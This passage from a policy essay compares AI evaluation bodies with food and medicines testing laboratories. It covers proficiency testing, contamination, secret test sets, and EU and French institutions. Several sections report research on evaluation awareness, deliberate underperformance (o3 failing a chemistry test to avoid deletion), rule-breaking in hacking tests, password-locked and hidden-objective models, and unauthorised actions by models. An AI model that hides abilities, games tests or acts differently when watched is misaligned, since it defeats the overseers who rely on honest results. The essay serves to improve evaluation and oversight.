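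Members of the network had already agreed on many general principles in 2025, such as reporting uncertainty and making evaluations repeatable. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to test whole AI systems, rather than models alone, among the open questions, which is a serious gap for anyone testing something like the railway's assistant.

### Comparing laboratories

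Written guidance tells a laboratory what to do, but it doesn't show whether the laboratory gets the right answer. Food and medicines laboratories check this through proficiency testing. An organiser might send every laboratory identical jars of honey with a known amount of antibiotic. The laboratories measure it without conferring, and each receives a score, usually

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ allowed standard deviation.

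A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores below −3 or above 3 has to find out what went wrong.

The mathematics test of November 2024 came closest to proficiency testing, since three laboratories independently tested the same published model. If an organiser had assigned the model a value of 96% and allowed a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the American laboratory's result would have been 0.4 standard deviations above that value, the British 1.2 below and Singapore's 6.1 below. Singapore would have failed the round and had to find and correct the fault, which it did anyway.

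But no organiser had assigned a value or scored the laboratories. The three laboratories discovered the problem because their results differed. If all three had made the same mistake, they would have agreed on a wrong figure.

The later exercises were less like proficiency testing. In February 2025 Singapore ran the language tests for everyone, and Japan and Australia repeated them in one language each to see whether the computing environment mattered. In the cyberattack part of the July exercise, the three laboratories agreed on a common starting point and then varied different settings. This was an efficient way to learn about methods, which was the aim, but it did not show how well each laboratory would do on its own.

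After the first exercise, the institutes agreed to use the same software and instructions for the cyberattack tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that this saved time when comparing results. But an error in shared software can affect every laboratory that uses it, so a proficiency test would be more informative if some laboratories used their own.

Another solution is to have one laboratory do all the testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme in which it tests models itself on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text. This avoids differences between laboratories, but a fault in NIST's method could affect every result.

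### Models as reference standards

A frozen open-weight model could serve as a reference standard. Every laboratory could keep an identical copy indefinitely, whereas pharmacopoeias have to replace their standards as they are used up. Before testing a new model, a laboratory would run the reference model on the same equipment. If the reference model scored well below its expected score, the laboratory would suspect its own set-up.

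A model can serve as a reference standard even though nobody knows its "true" ability. The organisers could assign it a score after several laboratories had tested it carefully, much as the World Health Organization assigns units to reference plasma.

The reference model would have to be about as capable as the models under test. One that solves a tenth of the Cybench tasks can't reveal a fault that affects only the tasks it fails. The organisers would therefore need to replace the reference model often, and test the old and new versions side by side to keep scores comparable. Testing a reference model would also do little to show whether a laboratory had found the best instructions for a different model.

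A model with a planted ability could help check how well laboratories' test methods work. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a weaker model. An organiser could send such a model to laboratories without the password. If the model solved 60% of problems with the password and a laboratory got it to solve 45% without, the laboratory would have recovered three-quarters of the ability, much as a chemist might recover part of the NDMA added to a tablet. Greenblatt and colleagues found that retraining on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full ability, but a laboratory without access to the model's weights might do much worse.

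Trials of this kind can also compare teams. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. Unlike the government exercises, this trial had a known right answer and a result for each team, although its aim was to study ways of auditing models. Later that year, AISI had one team train some of five models to underperform deliberately, and a second team could not reliably identify them.

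A drug that a chemist mixes into minced meat to test a method can be easier to extract than the same drug in meat from a treated animal, where it may have bound to the tissue. Similarly, an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden with a little extra training may be easier to recover than one that a model happens not to show. A laboratory could therefore find every deliberately hidden ability and still miss a natural one. Even so, a laboratory that fails to find the deliberately hidden abilities should not report that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

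## When a product is made to pass the test or can recognise it

In 2007 and 2008, dishonest suppliers got milk and a blood thinner past the standard tests, and people died. People who doubt the comparison between medicines and AI sometimes overlook this kind of cheating when they say that a tablet can't cheat. They are right that a tablet contains the same amount of drug in a laboratory as in a patient's stomach, whereas an AI model may notice that someone is testing it and behave differently.

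### Melamine and heparin

Laboratories usually measure the protein in milk indirectly. Protein contains nitrogen, while fat and sugar don't, so a chemist measures the total nitrogen in the sample and multiplies it by 6.38, the conversion factor that *Analytical Technologies for Milk Component Analysis* gives for milk. This works as long as nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein.

Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so a test that estimates protein from nitrogen counts each gram as about 4.2 grams of protein. Suppose a kilogram of milk contains 32 grams of protein and a trader replaces a quarter of the milk with water. The protein falls to 24 grams, but adding 1.9 grams of melamine brings the reading back to 32.

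Suppliers in China added melamine to milk on a large scale to pass protein tests, and the milk went into infant formula. Melamine can form crystals in the kidneys. In 2008 about 294,000 people fell ill, most of them small children; 51,900 went to hospital and six died, according to *Portable SpectroChip-Based Immunoassay Platform for Rapid and Accurate Melamine Quantification*.

Food laboratories then began to test for melamine itself. *Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed* describes a method that worked very well on dried milk but could not reliably detect melamine that chemists had added to rice and pea protein. The chemists switched from extracting the melamine with a solvent, acetonitrile, to a stronger method that used perchloric acid and recovered around 70% of it. Laboratories still use total nitrogen as the reference method for milk protein, so the melamine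 test supplements it.

Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. In 2007 the American pharmacopoeia's potency test measured how well a sample delayed the clotting of sheep plasma. Late that year, American patients on heparin began to have sudden severe reactions, including dangerous falls in blood pressure. The FDA received reports of at least 81 deaths after such reactions, although it could not show that heparin had caused each one.

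The heparin came from China and contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap material from animal cartilage. The contaminant delays clotting as heparin does, so the adulterated product passed the potency test, and the identity tests were too crude to tell the two substances apart. Researchers found the contaminant with nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals the chemical surroundings of the hydrogen atoms in a sample. The FDA published methods for detecting it in March 2008, and the American and European pharmacopoeias adopted them that year. In 2009 the American pharmacopoeia also replaced the clotting test with one that depends on antithrombin, a blood protein through which heparin works and the contaminant mostly doesn't.

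Neither the nitrogen test for milk nor the clotting test for heparin was specific, but this did little harm until someone had a reason to find a cheaper substance that gave the same reading. An AI company could similarly train a model on a test's questions and raise its score without making it much more capable. Unlike milk or heparin, an AI model might also recognise the test and behave differently during it.

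### Products that recognise a test

For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found that one car emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had written the rule into the software, where investigators could eventually find it. But an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and investigators would find no line of code that showed this.

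A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which experts wrote for a large group of governments, concluded that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly (reported in AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking the model, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal states.

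*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers from the British institute AISI, examined how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three private model families the newest did best.

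Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The figures also depend on the method, since questions chosen for one model can understate another's awareness by up to 0.08.

In a separate experiment with coding sessions from actual users, the models' answers also wrongly pointed to a test about 41% of the time when Claude Opus had done the work, and about 60% of the time when a Gemini model had. This matters because a model that classifies every session as a test has no basis for behaving worse with real users.

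Reading a model's reasoning shows whether it brings up the possibility of being tested without prompting. How often this happens varies so much that a laboratory can't apply the rate from one test to another. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the share of Anthropic's tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how hints about a user's preferences affect answers, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

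A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal states of six open-weight models when the prompt said they were talking to a real user and when it said they were talking to an evaluator. They used the difference to score other prompts, and at the best layer of each model this score separated tests from real conversations with a figure above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal score barely predicted which answers did. The weak correlation is partly to be expected when so few answers mention a test. The internal score may also reflect the style of test questions, which differs from ordinary chat.

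Anthropic uses a more elaborate version of this method on its own models. An AI investigator examines the internal states behind each conversation, and an AI judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures don't show whether treating the situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this. The criticism is fair, because readers of the safety results need to know the size and direction of the effect.

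### How much behaviour changes

Testers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing its internal signal that it is being tested and repeating the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to take harmful actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In April 2026, suppression increased deception slightly more in Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models, though Anthropic called the effect modest.

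Other experiments change the written reasoning instead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In 2026 Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The two groups studied different models and behaviour, so both could be right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also notes evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high awareness score alone therefore doesn't prove that a test result is wrong.

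The largest recent effect comes from a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one task, and models are rarely told so plainly that they are being tested. Still, a test that included the sentence would have made Fable 5.2 look much more honest than one that left it out, and even the 34% comes from an artificial task that the model may sometimes have recognised as a test.

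A model that thinks it is being tested does not always behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In other cases it thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic mostly looked at conversations from an early version of the model that its monitoring had already flagged, so these cases don't show how common either pattern is. They do show that a test can make a model look worse than it is, if the model would have been more careful with real people's files.

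A simple calculation shows how far awareness could weaken a good result. Suppose a model takes a share a of tests for tests and mistakes a share b of real conversations for tests. It behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves at some fixed rate. Then

measured failure rate ÷ real failure rate = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b).

If a is 80% and b is 50%, the measured failure rate is 0.4 times the real one, so a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 means a real rate of 1 in 400. To rule out a real rate of 1 in 100, the laboratory would need about 750 conversations without a failure instead of 300. As a approaches 100%, the measured rate approaches zero whatever the real rate is, and no number of conversations will reveal the real rate.

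The assumption that a model always behaves perfectly when it suspects a test is pessimistic, as the cases from Anthropic show. But the formula is too optimistic in assuming that a model recognises all kinds of test equally often. If the scenarios about weapons or sabotage look the most artificial, the model's awareness of being tested will distort the most important results most.

### Deliberate failure and cheating

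Tests of ability are less vulnerable when the model succeeds. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. A failure is harder to trust, because the model may have failed on purpose. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set. A laboratory that saw only the submitted answers would have concluded that the model was bad at chemistry. This adds to the problem of elicitation, because better tools and instructions may not help if the model is holding back.

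Success can also be misleading if the model found a way round the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analysed the institute's tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters while staying within set rules. Every model examined broke the rules at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The rate didn't rise or fall consistently with ability, so it probably depends on how each developer trains its models.

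When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI doesn't assume they meant to deceive anyone. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the rule-breaking either. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a result, which takes time, and they may still miss something.

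If a reference standard gives a reading outside its expected range, a chemist discards the whole run, including the results that looked fine. AI evaluators have begun to do something similar. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models in 2026 because the model so often mentioned being tested. Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish test-awareness scores beside their safety results. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to add that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on awareness.

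A public laboratory should decide before each test how much awareness of being tested would make the result inconclusive. Any threshold it chose now would be a rough guess, but setting one in advance would prevent the laboratory from choosing it after seeing a result it likes.

### Published tests

Manufacturers can look up how a laboratory will test their heparin. They can run the same test before shipping a batch, other laboratories can repeat it, and a company that fails can look for mistakes in the method. Publishing the method also helps fraudsters, as it did the traders who added melamine because they knew that the laboratory would measure nitrogen. But knowing the method is little help to a cheat if it measures the right thing. Food inspectors can publish their methods while keeping secret which shop they will visit and when.

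An AI test consists largely of its questions, which are much easier to spoil by publication than the tablet tests in a pharmacopoeia. Published questions may end up in a model's training data without anyone intending to cheat, which is known as contamination. The model may then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out.

Researchers can measure contamination by testing models on new questions similar to the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand school mathematics problems as difficult as those in a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination is a reason to check a score, and its extent varies by developer.

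Well-known questions can also help a model recognise a test. In March 2026 Anthropic described how awareness of being tested had affected Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a public test of web research. Keeping a published test out of a model's training data isn't enough if the model can search the internet, because the answers may still be online.

### NIST's unreleased data

NIST is trying secret test data in AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme it started in July. NIST (2026) describes AITE as a neutral service. Researchers or companies can submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

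NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests:

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety emergencies | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines misses and false alarms |

The programme is still small. It started with results from one example model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. None of the first three tests concerns dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Unreleased data protects them against contamination, but it wouldn't stop a model from recognising that a conversation about sabotage was a test.

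NIST keeps the test items secret but publishes a test plan and the scoring measure for each task, so outsiders can still judge whether the task is sensible. Food inspectors do something similar.

The data also has to stay secret during the test. When an evaluator sends questions to a model on a developer's own servers, the developer can record them, and it has the most to gain from doing so. NIST's closed environment avoids this if developers hand over their models. Developers that keep their weights private may refuse, and the evaluator would then need either a promise that the developer won't store the questions or a power like the EU's to make it switch off logging.

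A developer can learn from the scores even if it never sees a question. Suppose it submits ten versions of a model, each of which would on average answer half of a 600-question test correctly. Chance moves each score by about 2 percentage points, so the best of the ten will typically score about 3 points too high. If the developer could publish only that score, it would appear to have made progress. NIST posts every submitted system's results with the organisation's name, so readers can at least see how many attempts each organisation made.

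### What secrecy costs

Errors are harder to find in a secret test. Researchers found the faulty questions in MMLU because anyone could read them. Only the laboratory and whoever supplied the data can check an unpublished set for errors, and they may share blind spots. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones. Readers can't assess that risk without seeing how varied the items are.

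Secrecy can also be unfair. A company would know the answers if it had supplied the dataset or hired the person who wrote them. A laboratory can forbid companies to enter models in tests that use their own data, and ask people to declare if a company has hired them, but competitors have to trust that it has done so.

Keeping test questions secret does the most harm to a developer whose model fails. A food business can have its own expert review the documents behind a bad result. But if an AI testing laboratory reports that a model gave dangerous answers to 40 secret questions, the developer can't argue that 15 of those answers were harmless without seeing them. A mistake on a leaderboard does some damage to the developer's reputation, but when a result keeps a product off the market, the developer needs a way to challenge it.

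Governments can also keep far more secret than they need to prevent contamination. The American benchmark for cyberattack abilities is classified, and there are good reasons not to publish working attacks. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. A laboratory can keep its questions secret and still explain who chooses the tests, how it scores them and how a developer can object.

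### Public methods with private questions

The most practical compromise is to publish everything except the questions in current use. The laboratory would release the scoring rules, the software, a description of how it wrote the questions and a few dozen examples. If a developer disputed a result, an independent expert bound to secrecy could read the questions and answers and report whether the marking was fair. The laboratory could retire any question it had to show the developer.

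Examination boards write a new paper each year and publish the old ones, and AI laboratories could rotate their questions in the same way. A laboratory with 900 questions might replace 300 every three months and publish those it retired. Outsiders would then find the errors, though a few months late. Scores would stay comparable because the other 600 questions would carry over and the laboratory would run an old model on each new set. This would take 1,200 new questions a year, which is feasible for textbook chemistry but would be very expensive for simulated company networks, each of which can take experts weeks to build.

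A laboratory could also write a private test that closely matches a public one and give both to every model. A much higher score on the public test suggests that its questions were in the model's training data. With 600 questions in each test, the scores of a model that gets about half right could differ by almost 6 percentage points by chance, so only a larger gap would justify an accusation.

None of this makes a test harder to recognise. The remedy for Volkswagen's software was to measure cars on the road, which the EU has required for new models since 2017. Laboratory staff could test the railway's assistant in much the same way, by buying tickets, taking a train that runs late and asking for a refund. The conversation would be real, so the model would have little evidence that it was being tested.

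OpenAI has tried a cheaper method. It takes real conversations, removes the last answer from each and has a new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in a conversation to test how well this disguised its origin. The original model's style still affected whether other models took the conversation for a test. Real conversations also contain private information, so a public laboratory would need users' permission or the developer's help.

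Developers can monitor ordinary use directly. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1 and found that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved the model working round safety controls or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. Because this was real work, the model had less reason to suspect a test. But the figure comes from the developer and excludes any cases the monitor missed.

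Tests based on ordinary use work poorly for the rarest and worst dangers. Hardly any passenger asks a railway's assistant how to make a nerve agent, so a laboratory has to invent the request, and the model may recognise that it is invented. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is why evaluators looking for deception increasingly need to see inside the model. A laboratory with that access could suppress the model's signs of recognition, repeat the test and publish both results.

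## Sharing work, results and alerts between laboratories

When Portugal accepts a German certificate for a batch of vaccine, Portuguese officials rely on measurements by chemists they have probably never met. EU law requires them to, but they also have good reason to trust the measurements, because both countries' laboratories follow the same quality standard, use methods agreed by their network and let foreign colleagues audit them.

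### What makes a result acceptable abroad

The quality standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which applies to testing laboratories of every kind. It covers only how a laboratory works and sets no limits for any product. The laboratory must show that its staff can perform each test. It must also calibrate its instruments, check that its methods suit their purpose and estimate the uncertainty of its results. It must keep records detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct a test, look for pressures that could bias its work, and correct results that turn out to be wrong.

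An outside body can assess a laboratory against the standard and accredit it. For food, Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2017/625 generally makes accreditation compulsory for official laboratories. Accreditation covers a list of methods, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in rice may not be accredited to measure antibiotics in honey. If the list is flexible, the laboratory can add or modify methods after validating them itself, without waiting for a new assessment. AI evaluators would need the same freedom, because they may have to change their tests every few months.

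Accreditation does not make a laboratory independent. A drug company's own laboratory can obtain it, and many do.

The medicines laboratories also audit one another. According to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*, they carried out 239 joint audits between 1997 and 2023, including 15 full reassessments in 2023. At 15 a year, a network of about 70 laboratories could audit every member every four or five years. The EDQM also ran ten proficiency studies in 2023. In a separate exercise, 29 laboratories received a sample and had to identify the unknown substance in it.

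Shared methods make the laboratories' results comparable. In 2023 the network brought into force one new and 13 revised guidelines for vaccine batch release. Many laboratories also use the same statistical program, CombiStats, to analyse tests on biological products. The program had 960 licences that year.

Recognition depends on both a laboratory's competence and a legal duty to accept its results. EU authorities don't have to accept British batch certificates, however competent the British laboratory is. Even if they did, officials who distrusted a certificate would look for reasons to test the batch again.

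### How medicines laboratories divide the work

Work-sharing brings the largest gains for medicines that several countries have authorised jointly. From 2002 to 2015, a country that tested one of these products received results for an average of nine others from its partners, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *OMCL Network meets higher demand for independent experimental testing*. The laboratories enter their results in a common database that only control laboratories and health authorities can read. It held about 7,300 records at the end of 2015 and more than 17,800 at the end of 2023.

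Batch release avoids even more duplicate testing. EDQM's *OMCL Network discusses strategy and reviews past year’s activity at annual meeting* (2019) reports that the laboratories issued over 26,000 batch release certificates for human and veterinary products in 2018. If each importing country had repeated the tests, the laboratories would have needed several times as many staff, and manufacturers would have had to send samples to a laboratory in each country.

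Some laboratories also specialise. Eleven of them form a working group on gene therapies, which often use a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. The group has validated a method to measure how much of the virus's genetic material a product contains. Few countries have enough gene therapies on sale to justify developing such a method alone. EDQM (2025) describes work-sharing, mutual recognition and specialised centres as critical to the network's success.

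### Why AI evaluators would pool

Medicines laboratories pool their work mainly because no country could test thousands of products by itself. AI evaluators have far fewer products to test. If developers release 20 important models in a year and a team needs two weeks to test each one for hacking ability, one team could test them all in 40 weeks.

Specialists in hacking can't judge whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, so an evaluator needs different specialists for each danger. If ten countries each kept a team of eight specialists for each of four dangers, they would need 320 people. If they shared one team per danger, they would need 32, or 64 if a second team checked each result.

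Such people are hard to find, partly because developers want to hire them too. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, days before its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Danish medicines laboratory has 34. Eight think tanks asked the European Commission in an open letter to increase the AI unit's staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders (2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mostly on complaints.

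The AI Office also planned a €9.08 million tender for outside specialists, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender had six lots, five of them for particular kinds of risk. The average of about €1.5 million a lot would pay for only a small team. The British institute, AISI, is better off, with about eight times the American centre's budget and, by its own count in 2025, more than 100 technical staff.

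Sharing the work would also save time. A single laboratory that tested a model for four dangers one after another, at two weeks each, would need eight weeks. Four laboratories, each testing for one danger, could finish in two weeks, within the 30 days of early access that American developers may offer.

Equipment is easier to share than people, because any number of laboratories can test models on copies of one simulated company network. Under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are to build, by the end of 2026, a secure shared platform for testing how well AI can defend computer systems. Participants would bring their own model access and tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their methods. The Commission wants to adapt existing simulated networks and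 build new ones only for industries that have none.

That platform is for testing whether AI helps defenders. The Commission does not intend it for checking compliance with the AI Act, but the arrangement would suit safety testing too, because laboratories could share an expensive test environment without all using the same method.

AI evaluators would therefore gain less than medicines laboratories from dividing up a long list of products, and more from dividing up subjects. Dividing up subjects would make them more dependent on one another. Other laboratories can test Denmark's share of the tablets if its laboratory closes for a month, but if the only team that understands virus research loses access to a model, nobody can replace it in time. Vaccine companies already arrange a second laboratory in case the first breaks down, and an AI network would need a second team for each danger.

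### Measurements without certificates

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest AI counterpart to the medicines network. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025. The network aims to build shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised approaches to measurement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members have run joint exercises and agreed on guidance, but they have no regular programme of audits, no scored proficiency tests and no duty to recognise one another's results.

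They also have little to recognise, because a report from AISI, unlike a German batch certificate, has no legal force even in its own country, let alone in Japan.

The members could still accept one another's measurements. A batch certificate combines a measurement with a verdict, which works because the EU has approved the same specification for everyone. AI evaluators have no common limits, but if AISI found that a model had completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, Japan could accept that finding and decide for itself whether three was too many. This would need no treaty, and Japan would not have to build its own simulated network.

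Japan would need to know exactly what AISI had done. UK AISI says network members agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers make many decisions they don't report, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena wants a public classification that would make these choices visible. Public evaluators make such choices too. A laboratory that stopped after a week without finding a weakness should report why it stopped, because another country might think a week is too short.

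The EU has tried peer review of evaluations at least once. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a network of European model evaluators reviewed outside assessments of AI models at a workshop in spring 2025. The Commission used the results to prepare its rules on evaluations and planned no more workshops. The medicines network's audits build trust better because they recur, so a laboratory that has become careless will eventually be audited again.

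### The testing structures in Article 84

The EU's AI Act also provides for public testing laboratories. *Article 84* requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". These structures would take on the tasks that EU product law gives to its testing facilities, including testing products at an authority's request and developing new methods. They would also give independent technical advice to the Commission, national authorities and the board of member states' representatives. The closest equivalents in food control are the EU reference laboratories.

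The European Commission began with a pilot project, offering €1.5 million in 2024 for a consortium to develop and try out test procedures, train national authorities and recommend how permanent facilities should work (*Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, 2024). It has since awarded the grant. Article 84 has applied since 2 August 2026 but sets no deadline for designating facilities, and no designation had come to light by early December.

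The delay may not matter much yet. The structures are meant to help national authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left Article 84 unchanged but postponed the main rules for such high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. A laboratory that opened now would have few requirements to test against. The regulation also lets the AI Office borrow experts and investigators from willing national authorities for the AI systems it supervises directly, which could help an office with so few staff.

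The Commission has a separate plan for the most capable models. It reports that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and it intends to support a European "evaluation capacity" in 2027. This body would have to cover cybersecurity and would support the AI Office's work, but it would not certify that models comply with the Act. The EU could therefore have one public laboratory for AI systems and another for the models inside them. The two should cooperate because a fault in an AI system can have more than one source. Wrong answers from the railway's assistant, for example, could come from the model or from the railway's own instructions.

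### France's INESIA

France has pooled existing public bodies instead of building a new laboratory. Its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) started in early 2025 and is not a separate legal entity. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science research institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE) and PEReN, a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer the work.

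This arrangement suits a field that needs several kinds of specialist. ANSSI knows how attackers break into networks, and LNE has long experience of calibration, measurement uncertainty and the other subjects of ISO/IEC 17025, which most AI evaluators have had to learn from scratch. France also didn't have to compete with AI companies to staff a whole institute. But each body keeps its own managers and priorities, so ANSSI's experts might have no time for evaluations during a cybersecurity emergency.

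Other countries could copy this more easily than they could copy AISI, because most already have a metrology institute and a cybersecurity agency. A small country could offer the international network one good team from an existing body instead of a weak institute that tries to cover everything.

### Accrediting private evaluators

Private organisations already do much of the testing of AI models. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of the most capable models can sign, requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to give the AI Office any resulting reports. Somebody therefore has to decide which evaluators are qualified and independent.

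The AI Office is developing a scoring system for external evaluators and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject, be able to test for the relevant risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The Office chose them partly for their experience in evaluating models, so it will presumably score some of the organisations that advised it. The field is so small that the Office could hardly have found enough experts otherwise.

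Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is a harder problem than a lack of skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still depend on tests by the companies or by evaluators that the companies choose. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. An evaluator that a developer can drop after a bad report has a reason to be lenient, and a clearinghouse could remove that reason if it also chose the evaluator. Vaccine companies also choose and pay the laboratory that checks a batch, but they must choose a public one, which doesn't need their business to survive.

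Businesses have begun to offer certificates without waiting for an official system. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI, the British standards organisation, launched schemes in October 2026 that cover the performance of language models, biometric systems and risk management. In the United States, Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors under a White House agreement that relies on independent assessments. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if governments required accreditation, but the question is fair. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

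Accreditors can already check an evaluator's records, training and conflicts of interest. They can't yet confirm that its test for deception detects deception, because nobody has validated such a test the way chemists validate a method for measuring NDMA. Accrediting an evaluator for "AI safety" in general would therefore overstate what accreditors had confirmed. It would be better to list the specific methods covered, as food control does, starting with simple ones such as running a fixed set of questions and reporting the score with its uncertainty.

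Some evaluators want to work inside the companies. In an "embedded" evaluation, outside experts get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on the subject for January 2027. The questions include who could grade such evaluators, how to credit work they did under confidentiality agreements, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their reports. The last question matters most for sharing. Another country can't repeat months of work inside a company, so it would have to rely on the published report, which would be of little use if heavily redacted.

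### Secrecy and dependence on two countries

Tests for dangerous abilities involve more secrets than tests of tablets do. The American benchmark for cyberattacks is classified, so a foreign government told that a model scored below the threshold would not know how hard the test was. It could trust the result only on the source's record, as it does with an ally's intelligence. Close allies may accept that, but most members of the international network are unlikely to see the evidence.

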